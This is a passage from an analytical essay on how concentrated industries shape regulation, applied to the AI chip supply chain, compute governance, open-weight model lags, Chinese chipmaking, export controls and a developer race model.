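| CFCs, from 1986 | 5 | Yes | Yes, DuPont | Ban |
| Methyl bromide, from 1992 | 2 | No | No | Ban, with crop exemptions for a decade |

Support from a powerful company, in the same industry or a neighbouring one, seems to matter more than the number of makers, which doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. The same pattern appeared later with cigarettes, when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products in 2009 with the support of Philip Morris, which had about half the market. Its rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to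 catch up.

The effect of controlling the evidence is harder to separate from the effects of the other conditions. The lead industry lost control of research at about the same time as carmakers turned against lead and President Nixon set up the EPA, so any of these could have been decisive. But Kehoe's position shows how concentration can help an industry control the evidence, because a small industry paid for most of the science on its own product for decades, with little independent work to contradict it. CFC makers never had that advantage, because government and university scientists could measure the ozone layer themselves.

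Five cases can't show how often concentrated industries obstruct rules. Most of these cases are well known because someone sued and obtained the companies' papers, and an industry that quietly accepted a safety rule would leave no such record.

Fragmented industries have blocked rules too. In the early 1990s, about 600 American companies made dietary supplements. When the FDA proposed stricter regulation, manufacturers and health-food shops urged customers to write to Congress, which received a flood of letters. A 1994 law let companies sell most supplements without first proving them safe, and left the FDA to prove that a product was dangerous. California's strawberry growers solved the free-rider problem with a compulsory levy, paid to a state commission, which helped fund the economic research behind the American requests for methyl bromide. The levy is one of Olson's selective incentives,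 like compulsory union membership.

An industry can lobby successfully without being concentrated, although concentration removes the need for a levy or a letter-writing campaign. Concentration matters more for methods that depend on secrecy. Three carmakers could agree to hold back a technology for five years, but 600 supplement companies could hardly have kept such an agreement secret. Small firms also have less need to defeat a rule before it passes, because they may be able to ignore it afterwards, as the Chinese foam makers did when they went back to CFC-11 despite the ban.

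## How concentrated AI development and chipmaking are

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, rely on specialised chips for compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Very few companies can design these chips, manufacture them or build the machines that manufacture them. Some stages of this supply chain are more concentrated than the CFC industry was in 1986, but the most concentrated stages are also the furthest from decisions about which models to train and release.

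### Machines, factories and memory

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need the short wavelengths of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that only the Dutch company ASML has developed commercial EUV machines. Each has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. China has built a prototype, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that it had made no chips. Chinese claims of a breakthrough followed in October, but *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) still described a large gap between China and ASML that month.

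EUV is a chokepoint for only the best AI chips. Older deep-ultraviolet machines can print fairly fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, though this costs more and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes AI chips for Huawei this way.

Most AI companies hire a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives Taiwan's TSMC 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9 per cent and SMIC 5.4 per cent. These figures include cheap chips for televisions and cars. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a 2024 estimate that put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at 90 per cent. TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, used its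 technology.

TSMC's share is smaller if the market includes companies that make chips of their own design. On such a definition, Zeng (2026) expects in *Foundry 2.0* that TSMC will have 44 per cent in 2026. TSMC alone would then contribute 0.19 to the HHI, compared with 0.53 on TrendForce's definition. The broader market is a better guide to who could make advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought out devices using 2nm, the newest generation of manufacturing, in early 2026, before TSMC did. But those devices were processors for laptops and phones, and neither company has yet taken much of the AI business.

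AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Three companies supply it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent of revenue, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent, so the effective number of suppliers rose from 2.1 to 2.6 although no company entered or left. Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment firm Bernstein estimated from Korean export statistics that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion (reported in Kwon, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, 2026).

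### Designers, owners and developers

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading. The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research organisation, converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s, although its advantage in practice may be larger or smaller.

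Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, which gives Nvidia 66 per cent of the five companies' total. The OECD puts Nvidia's share above 80 per cent, but it counts only graphics processors, which leaves out Google's custom chips.

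By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's figures for the next four owners: Microsoft with just under 3.5 million, Amazon with about 2.5 million, Meta with 2.25 million and Oracle with just over 1 million. Together the five owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

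The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them to develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while much of Google's and Meta's goes to choosing which advertisements and videos to show people or, in Google's case, to customers who rent it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta and 615,000 for SpaceXAI, which is part of SpaceX, the dominant satellite company.

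| Stage and unit | Date | Largest shares | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial EUV machines | June 2026 | ASML 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Most advanced chips, by foundry | 2024 | TSMC about 90% | 0.81–0.82 | 1.2 |
| All foundry revenue | Q2 2026 | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| AI chips shipped, by designer, in H100-equivalents | Q4 2025 | Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
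| HBM revenue | Q2 2026 | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Compute used by five US developers, in H100-equivalents | December 2025 | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Compute owned, in H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Google 25%, Microsoft 17%, Amazon 13% | 0.12–0.14 | 7–8 |

The ownership range assumes that no company outside the top five owns more than Oracle. Even the upper end is below 0.18, the HHI at which US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated.

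The figure for developers leaves out Chinese laboratories, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover. The omission has a limited effect because Chinese companies own the equivalent of only about 1 million H100s in total. If a single Chinese developer used all of them, the effective number of developers would rise from 4.5 to 5.4, and if many small ones shared them, it would rise to 6.1. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are also very uncertain. If DeepMind had 2.5 million H100-equivalents, the top of Epoch's range, the effective number for the five American developers would fall to 4.1.

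### Counting states

The supply chain looks different when the actors are states rather than companies. The next table assigns each company to the country where it is headquartered, although many American companies also own data centres abroad.

| Stage | Largest state | China's share | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial EUV machines | Netherlands, 100% | None | 1.0 |
| All foundry revenue | Taiwan, 78% | 8–9% | 1.6 |
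| HBM revenue | South Korea, 82% | None listed | 1.4 |
| AI chips shipped, by designer | United States, 97% | 3% | 1.1 |
| Compute owned | United States, at least 71% | Just over 5% | 1.1–2.0 |

Every stage has a dominant state, but it isn't always the same one. The United States leads in chip design and data centres, but its companies depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and mostly Korean memory.

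The chip supply chain favours control in a way that nuclear supply did not, because a company that wants to make advanced AI chips needs a willing supplier at every stage, while a state that wanted reactor parts needed only one. If four states each controlled one essential stage and each independently refused half of the time, a buyer could obtain supplies from all four only about 6 per cent of the time. South Korea has less control than this example assumes, because Micron, an American company, could replace some Korean memory.

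China has chokepoints of its own that the table doesn't include. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China's hold on critical raw materials, magnets and batteries would let it disrupt American manufacturing of robots and other AI devices. A government that withholds chips from China therefore has to consider what China might withhold in return.

China's share of leading models is much larger than its share of compute. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from Europe. China produced about a quarter of these models, but a year later its companies owned only about a twentieth of the world's compute. Some of the difference comes from Epoch's figures leaving out compute that Chinese developers rent abroad, and a count of models also gives small and large models equal weight.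 Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China together account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models.

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that a few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states have power over markets, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. A rule about releasing models would need the five or so leading developers to comply, but a rule about selling chips could work without any of them agreeing to it.

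### Companies that own and supply one another

The developers are less independent than an effective number of 4.5 implies. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, and Google owns one of its main competitors, Google DeepMind. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic has also agreed to rent one whole data centre and part of another from xAI, a SpaceX subsidiary. The first has a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

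Anthropic makes its own decisions about training and release, so counting it and Google DeepMind as one actor would overstate concentration. Doing so would lower the effective number of developers from 4.5 to 3.1. However, a cloud company that could withdraw a rival's compute has some influence over that rival.

Investments and supply deals connect other stages too. ASML took a stake of about 11 per cent in the French developer Mistral in 2025, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. The OECD reports that Nvidia has invested in Intel and that AMD has a major supply arrangement with OpenAI. Competing chip designers also share factories. Google's chips, for example, go through the American chip company Broadcom to TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A stoppage at TSMC would therefore hit Google as well as Nvidia.

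Shared suppliers make rules easier to enforce, because one company can provide information about several developers or stop supplying them. They may also make rules harder to pass. If a safety rule slows the growth of a chip company's customers, a company that has invested in those customers loses sales and its shares in them lose value. By the reasoning that applied to leaded petrol, it has more reason to pay for a campaign against the rule.

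### The case for governing AI through compute

Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for controlling AI through compute, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Training an AI model takes compute, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, so people can easily copy them and hide the copies. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies supply it.

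Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need so much electricity. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips alone. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts, enough for roughly 110,000 American homes. Utilities would notice that demand, and satellites could photograph the cluster's buildings and cooling equipment.

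Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects. Only one company can hold a given chip, and a supplier can refuse to sell more, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone.

Computing power is quantifiable because the number of chips, their speed and the time they run set an upper limit on the size of a training run. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An official could therefore tell that a company was able to exceed that threshold just from how many chips it had and for how long.

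Sastry and colleagues described three uses for these properties. Governments could require reports on large clusters, to learn who could train advanced models. They could change who gets compute, for instance by subsidising safety research. They could also enforce rules by denying chips to violators, or eventually by building limits into the chips.

Researchers later looked for points of control beyond chip sales. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed that cloud companies verify their largest customers' identities, record their compute use and help enforce rules against them. Since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, a regulator could compare a developer's account of a training run with its cloud provider's. Google would have a conflict of interest, though, because it would be reporting on a competitor.

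A chip company also loses less by refusing a buyer when chips are scarce. Suppose Nvidia turns down an order for 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. With a gross margin of 70 per cent, it gives up $1.75 billion of gross profit. But if the factories that make its chips are fully booked, as TrendForce reports of TSMC's most important production lines, Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else and lose almost nothing. P in the formula for export controls is then close to zero. P would rise again if supply caught up with demand.

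### How many actors have enough

These arguments are strongest if only very large amounts of compute are dangerous. The table shows how many clusters the world's 20 million H100-equivalents could form if each cluster ran for 90 days at the same 40 per cent of rated speed.

| H100s in each cluster | Operations in 90 days | Most clusters the world's chips could form |
|---|---|---|
| 3,250 | 10²⁵ | About 6,000 |
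| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 20 |

If training a dangerous model took a million H100s, there would be few actors to watch. By Epoch's central estimates, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had that many at the end of 2025, and they also needed much of their compute to serve customers. If training took 3,250, thousands of organisations might be able to buy or rent enough. The required number falls as developers learn to train more efficiently. If that number halves every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today will take 12,500 in three years.

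Shares of the total can therefore be misleading, as they were for uranium, when the few per cent that General Groves's trust did not control were enough for a bomb. China's 5 per cent is about ten times the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2023, which was equivalent to 103,000 H100s. Smuggling adds to China's compute, and Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls.

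Control over new chips still matters because the world's total compute grows so fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. If a country with 5 per cent of the total bought no new chips while the total tripled, its share would fall to 1.7 per cent. The country would fall behind in building the most capable models, but it could still do everything it could do the year before. Denying chips therefore works better for preserving a lead than for preventing a harm that needs only a fixed amount of compute.

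Developers can also gain AI capabilities without owning the chips used to produce them. Rhodium Group's examples are renting compute from foreign cloud companies and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation gives the new model some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating its expensive training run. New rules could restrict both practices, but they would have to apply to customers, who far outnumber chipmakers.

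Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued more generally that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and that smaller models often outperform older, larger ones. A specialised biology model, for instance, might be dangerous even if training it took little compute. Sastry and colleagues accepted that compute is a poor tool for governing such models. They also warned that compute controls could invade privacy and concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran them.

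### Users of published models

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or change it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make many of the most capable ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads in the latest year it covered, and American developers for just under 16 per cent.

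These download shares are much less useful for governance than shares of chip production. One download may serve millions of people or nobody, and users can copy a model without returning to the website. The developer can't recall a downloaded model, whereas a company that keeps its parameters private can refuse a customer or change the model for everyone.

Running a published model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, could run it. Modifying a model to remove its safeguards is also much cheaper than training it. A rule about releasing such models might need only a handful of developers to agree, but once a model is released, a rule about its use would have to cover everyone with a suitable server.

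## Whether concentration in AI will last

The number of companies that can train the most capable AI models may stay small while the number that can match last year's models keeps growing. Which group matters depends on the danger. If only the newest models could cause a disaster, governments would have to watch just a few frontier developers. If a fixed level of capability is enough, such as a certain level of skill at hacking computer networks, the number of key actors rises every year, however far ahead the leaders are.

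### Why efficiency helps leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how the two groups change. In the model, better hardware gives more computing operations per dollar and better algorithms give more performance per operation, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

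This has two effects in the model, both adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which also helps the actors with the largest budgets.

Suppose that a capability would cost $3 billion to train today, that costs fall threefold a year, and that three actors can spend $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000. The first can afford the capability after one year, the second after 5.2 years and the third after 9.4. By the time the second actor can afford it, the first actor's budget buys training that would cost $300 billion today. More actors then have access to the capability, but the first can still buy a hundred times as much compute as the second.

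The leading developers' advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves them. Pilz and colleagues hoped that leaders could use their better models for defence, for example to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. They thought this might fail in biology, where even a much stronger model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

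### How long a capability stays expensive

If a capability costs C today and the cost falls g-fold a year, it costs C/gᵗ after t years. It comes within a budget B after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g) years.

Going from $1 billion to $10 million takes 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2 years if g is 10. An actor with a tenth of the budget waits only 2.1 years longer in the first case and one year longer in the second, so the wait doesn't grow in proportion to the difference in budget.

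Estimates of g for training vary a lot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a yearly gain of about 1.3-fold from cheaper hardware and threefold from better algorithms, or 3.9-fold together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold for algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year, but individual cases ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

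| Yearly fall in compute needed | g, with hardware 1.3 times cheaper | Years from $1 billion to $10 million | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 3-fold | 3.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 6-fold | 7.8 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 10-fold | 13 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Some of these estimates may leave out improvements made after the main training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports Anthropic's informal estimate that such improvements add another threefold gain a year. But small developers may gain less than large ones, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gains depend heavily on scale. For training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a billionth of the European threshold for systemic risk, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, compared with earlier estimates of 22,000-fold for the field. A $10 million run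 uses far more than 10¹⁶ operations, so it probably gets much more of the benefit, though perhaps not all of it.

The formula also counts only the final training run. A newcomer starting from nothing has to pay for engineers, data and failed experiments as well, so the real wait is probably longer.

The price of using a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one, by most estimates of training cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall at 13-fold a year for a given benchmark score (the match with the g of 13 in the last row of the table is a coincidence). In their example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions dropped 750-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent, which is well above their average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025)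 cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. A lower price lets more people use models that have already been trained, but it doesn't show how many could train one.

### What keeps the leading group small

The newest capabilities are getting more expensive to develop, even as older ones get cheaper. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Because a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year, the cost of such a run grows about 3.8-fold. If a leading model cost $1 billion to train today and these trends continued, training a leading model in three years would cost about $57 billion, and training one equivalent to today's would cost about $17 million.

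Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, more than twenty times what it spent in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. No company can sustain such growth for long, and when the leaders' budgets level off, slower-growing rivals will have a chance to catch up.

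Long compute contracts also favour the leading developers, because they reserve data centres and chips that newcomers would need. This matters most while chips are scarce. If demand slowed, the leading developers would be paying for capacity they didn't need, and might rent it cheaply to the same newcomers.

AI that helps with AI research could widen the gap further. Rhodium Group reports that leading developers have started using their models to build the next ones. If a leader's algorithms improved sixfold a year and everyone else's threefold, after two years the leader would get four times as much from each chip as its rivals. Pilz and colleagues noted that developers had stopped publishing their best methods, which then spread mainly when employees changed jobs. But if the discoveries leaked, g would rise for everyone, and the wait for a $10 million copy would fall from 3.4 years to 2.2.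 Automated research could therefore help the leaders stay ahead and bring dangerous capabilities within reach of more people sooner.

### How far behind the published models are

The waiting times above assume each actor trains its own model. Publishing a model's parameters removes the wait for everyone who can run it, so the lag of the best open-weight models may matter more than g.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days before an open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it was released on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases ranged from 71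 days behind for Llama 3.1 in 2024 to 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so the lag has not shrunk steadily.

The lag is usually longer on harder or less familiar tests.

| What was tested | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Overall index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Overall index, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
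| Hacking, single skills, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4–5 months |
| Hacking, long simulated attacks, mid-2026 (AISI) | About 7 months or more |
| Hacking, combined index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The AISI figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seemed to be closing, though Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show it closing further. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged the same leading open-weight model, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can train on questions like those in public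 tests, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar tasks.

Even the longer lags are short compared with the waiting times in the previous table. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute should be about 13 months behind, and one with half the leader's compute about three months behind. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned little more than half as much compute as OpenAI was using, so a single Chinese developer probably had much less than half, and something other than compute must be helping to keep the lags short.

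Distillation is one likely explanation. Rhodium Group describes allegations that Chinese developers do it on an industrial scale. Distillation can quickly bring a follower close to the leader, but it can't by itself put the follower ahead, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. Published research and heavy training for benchmarks may explain the rest.

Stealing a model could eliminate the lag. Pilz and colleagues considered rival companies, governments and large terrorist groups as possible thieves. Even a trillion-parameter model would fit on a portable drive.

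Open-weight models already have capabilities that worry governments. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Such models are also getting easier to run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

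### Chinese chips

A second supply chain would do more to change who can reach the frontier, because it would let China build large clusters without foreign consent. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Measured in H100-equivalents, its estimated output is 880,000, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

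Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

After that, the chips themselves become the larger problem. Without EUV machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking two layers of circuits, but its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, and Nvidia expects to stack denser layers two years earlier. Huawei is more competitive at linking chips. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, though chips far apart in such a system communicate more slowly. Huawei's software is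 also less mature than Nvidia's.

Who can lead in AI and who can train a model above the European threshold for systemic risk are separate questions. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre. That is too little to lead, but at 40 per cent of rated speed the centre could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 25 times the European threshold.

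### Export controls as a supplier group

American controls on AI chips resemble the supplier groups for nuclear and missile technology, except that one government writes most of the rules and has to persuade a few others to follow them. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) concludes that the controls have slowed China's AI ambitions without crippling them. That seems about right. The controls have kept SMIC from buying EUV machines, and Chinese developers themselves name compute as the main limit on their ability to compete.

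The controls had significant gaps. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the restrictions on it took effect. Epoch AI also reports that Huawei obtained roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company. Smuggling has continued, but nobody knows how much. Epoch AI bases its estimate for HBM on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses compute unless suppliers have to identify their customers.

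Smuggling alone probably can't close the gap. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Legal sales could matter more. In early 2026 the United States approved licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so three million would provide more than three times the compute of Huawei's 2026 output.

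Other suppliers have not always followed the American rules either. Stacking chips involves etching tiny vertical channels through the silicon. Controls cover the machines that the American company Lam Research makes for this step, but not those of its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. The machines that bond the layers together are largely uncontrolled. Besi, a leading Dutch maker of bonding machines, made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. In the formula for export controls, q is close to zero for these tools.

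The controls may hasten a second supply chain, but this is harder to judge. They give Chinese chip designers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and those customers find the faults in Huawei's software. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, later reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (August 2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train new ones.

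China was developing its own AI chips years before the current boom, however, so some of this would have happened without controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The controls have probably sped up Chinese chip design and software, where demand helps most, while slowing manufacturing, where China needs foreign machines. If Chinese manufacturing does catch up, the controls will have delayed China but helped make the chokepoint ineffective.

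### Forecasts and what would test them

Most forecasts of lasting concentration are about chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia will make in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks Huawei would make less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased its output a hundredfold by 2027. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures only if Huawei's output is limited to chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, for which the gap with Nvidia in 2026 is nearly 200-fold.

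Forecasts of wider access are mostly about models. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the shrinking lag between open and closed models to the day it would reach zero. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, although on a different index. The newsletter Interconnects has so far been more accurate in saying that open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed ones keep unlocking more valuable tasks. Rhodium Group predicted in 2026 that China would match Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, within months. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to the public version of Mythos, on Raschka's overall index, but that doesn't establish that it is as good at hacking.

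A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thought China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030 if it masters EUV lithography and electricity shortages hold back American data centres. Epoch AI's forecast mostly stops at 2030, so it doesn't rule this out.

These measurements would help to tell the forecasts apart:

| Measurement | Latest value | Would suggest lasting concentration | Would suggest wider access |
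|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's compute output relative to Nvidia's | Under 4% in 2026 | A fall towards 1% once the stockpile is gone | More than 11% in 2028 |
| Commercial chips from Chinese EUV machines | None | None before 2031 | Large-scale production before 2030 |
| Growth of leading developers' compute spending | 3- to 4-fold a year | Leaders keep outgrowing rivals | Leaders level off while rivals grow |
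| Open-weight lag on hacking tests | 6–7 months | More than a year | Under 3 months |
| Compute needed to match a fixed capability | Falls perhaps 2- to 10-fold a year | Near the low end | Near or above the high end |

The first three rows mainly concern who can reach the frontier, and the last two concern who can reach a fixed level of danger. The Huawei figure should be informative soon, because 2027 will be the first year without the stockpile.

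A leading developer's unreleased models are the hardest thing to measure. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company keeps its best model for its own research and sells a weaker one, the lag between public models can shrink while the company's real lead grows. Outsiders could check this only if developers disclosed when an internal model first reached each score.

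## What AI's small number of leading actors has produced so far

An AI developer that takes time to make its system safe risks losing to a competitor that doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out an early and influential model of this problem, in which adding competitors usually raises the danger.

### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as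 bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also makes the team's AI riskier if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The two balance when

s = µ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if that is more than 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. In a larger field, each team is less likely to win and so less likely to bear the cost of its own recklessness.

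The table applies the model's formulas to two and five teams with an enmity of 1. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That makes up for the largest possible difference in capability when µ is 1, but only a tenth of it when µ is 10.

| What each team knows | Risk at µ = 1 (2 teams, 5 teams) | Risk at µ = 2 | Risk at µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
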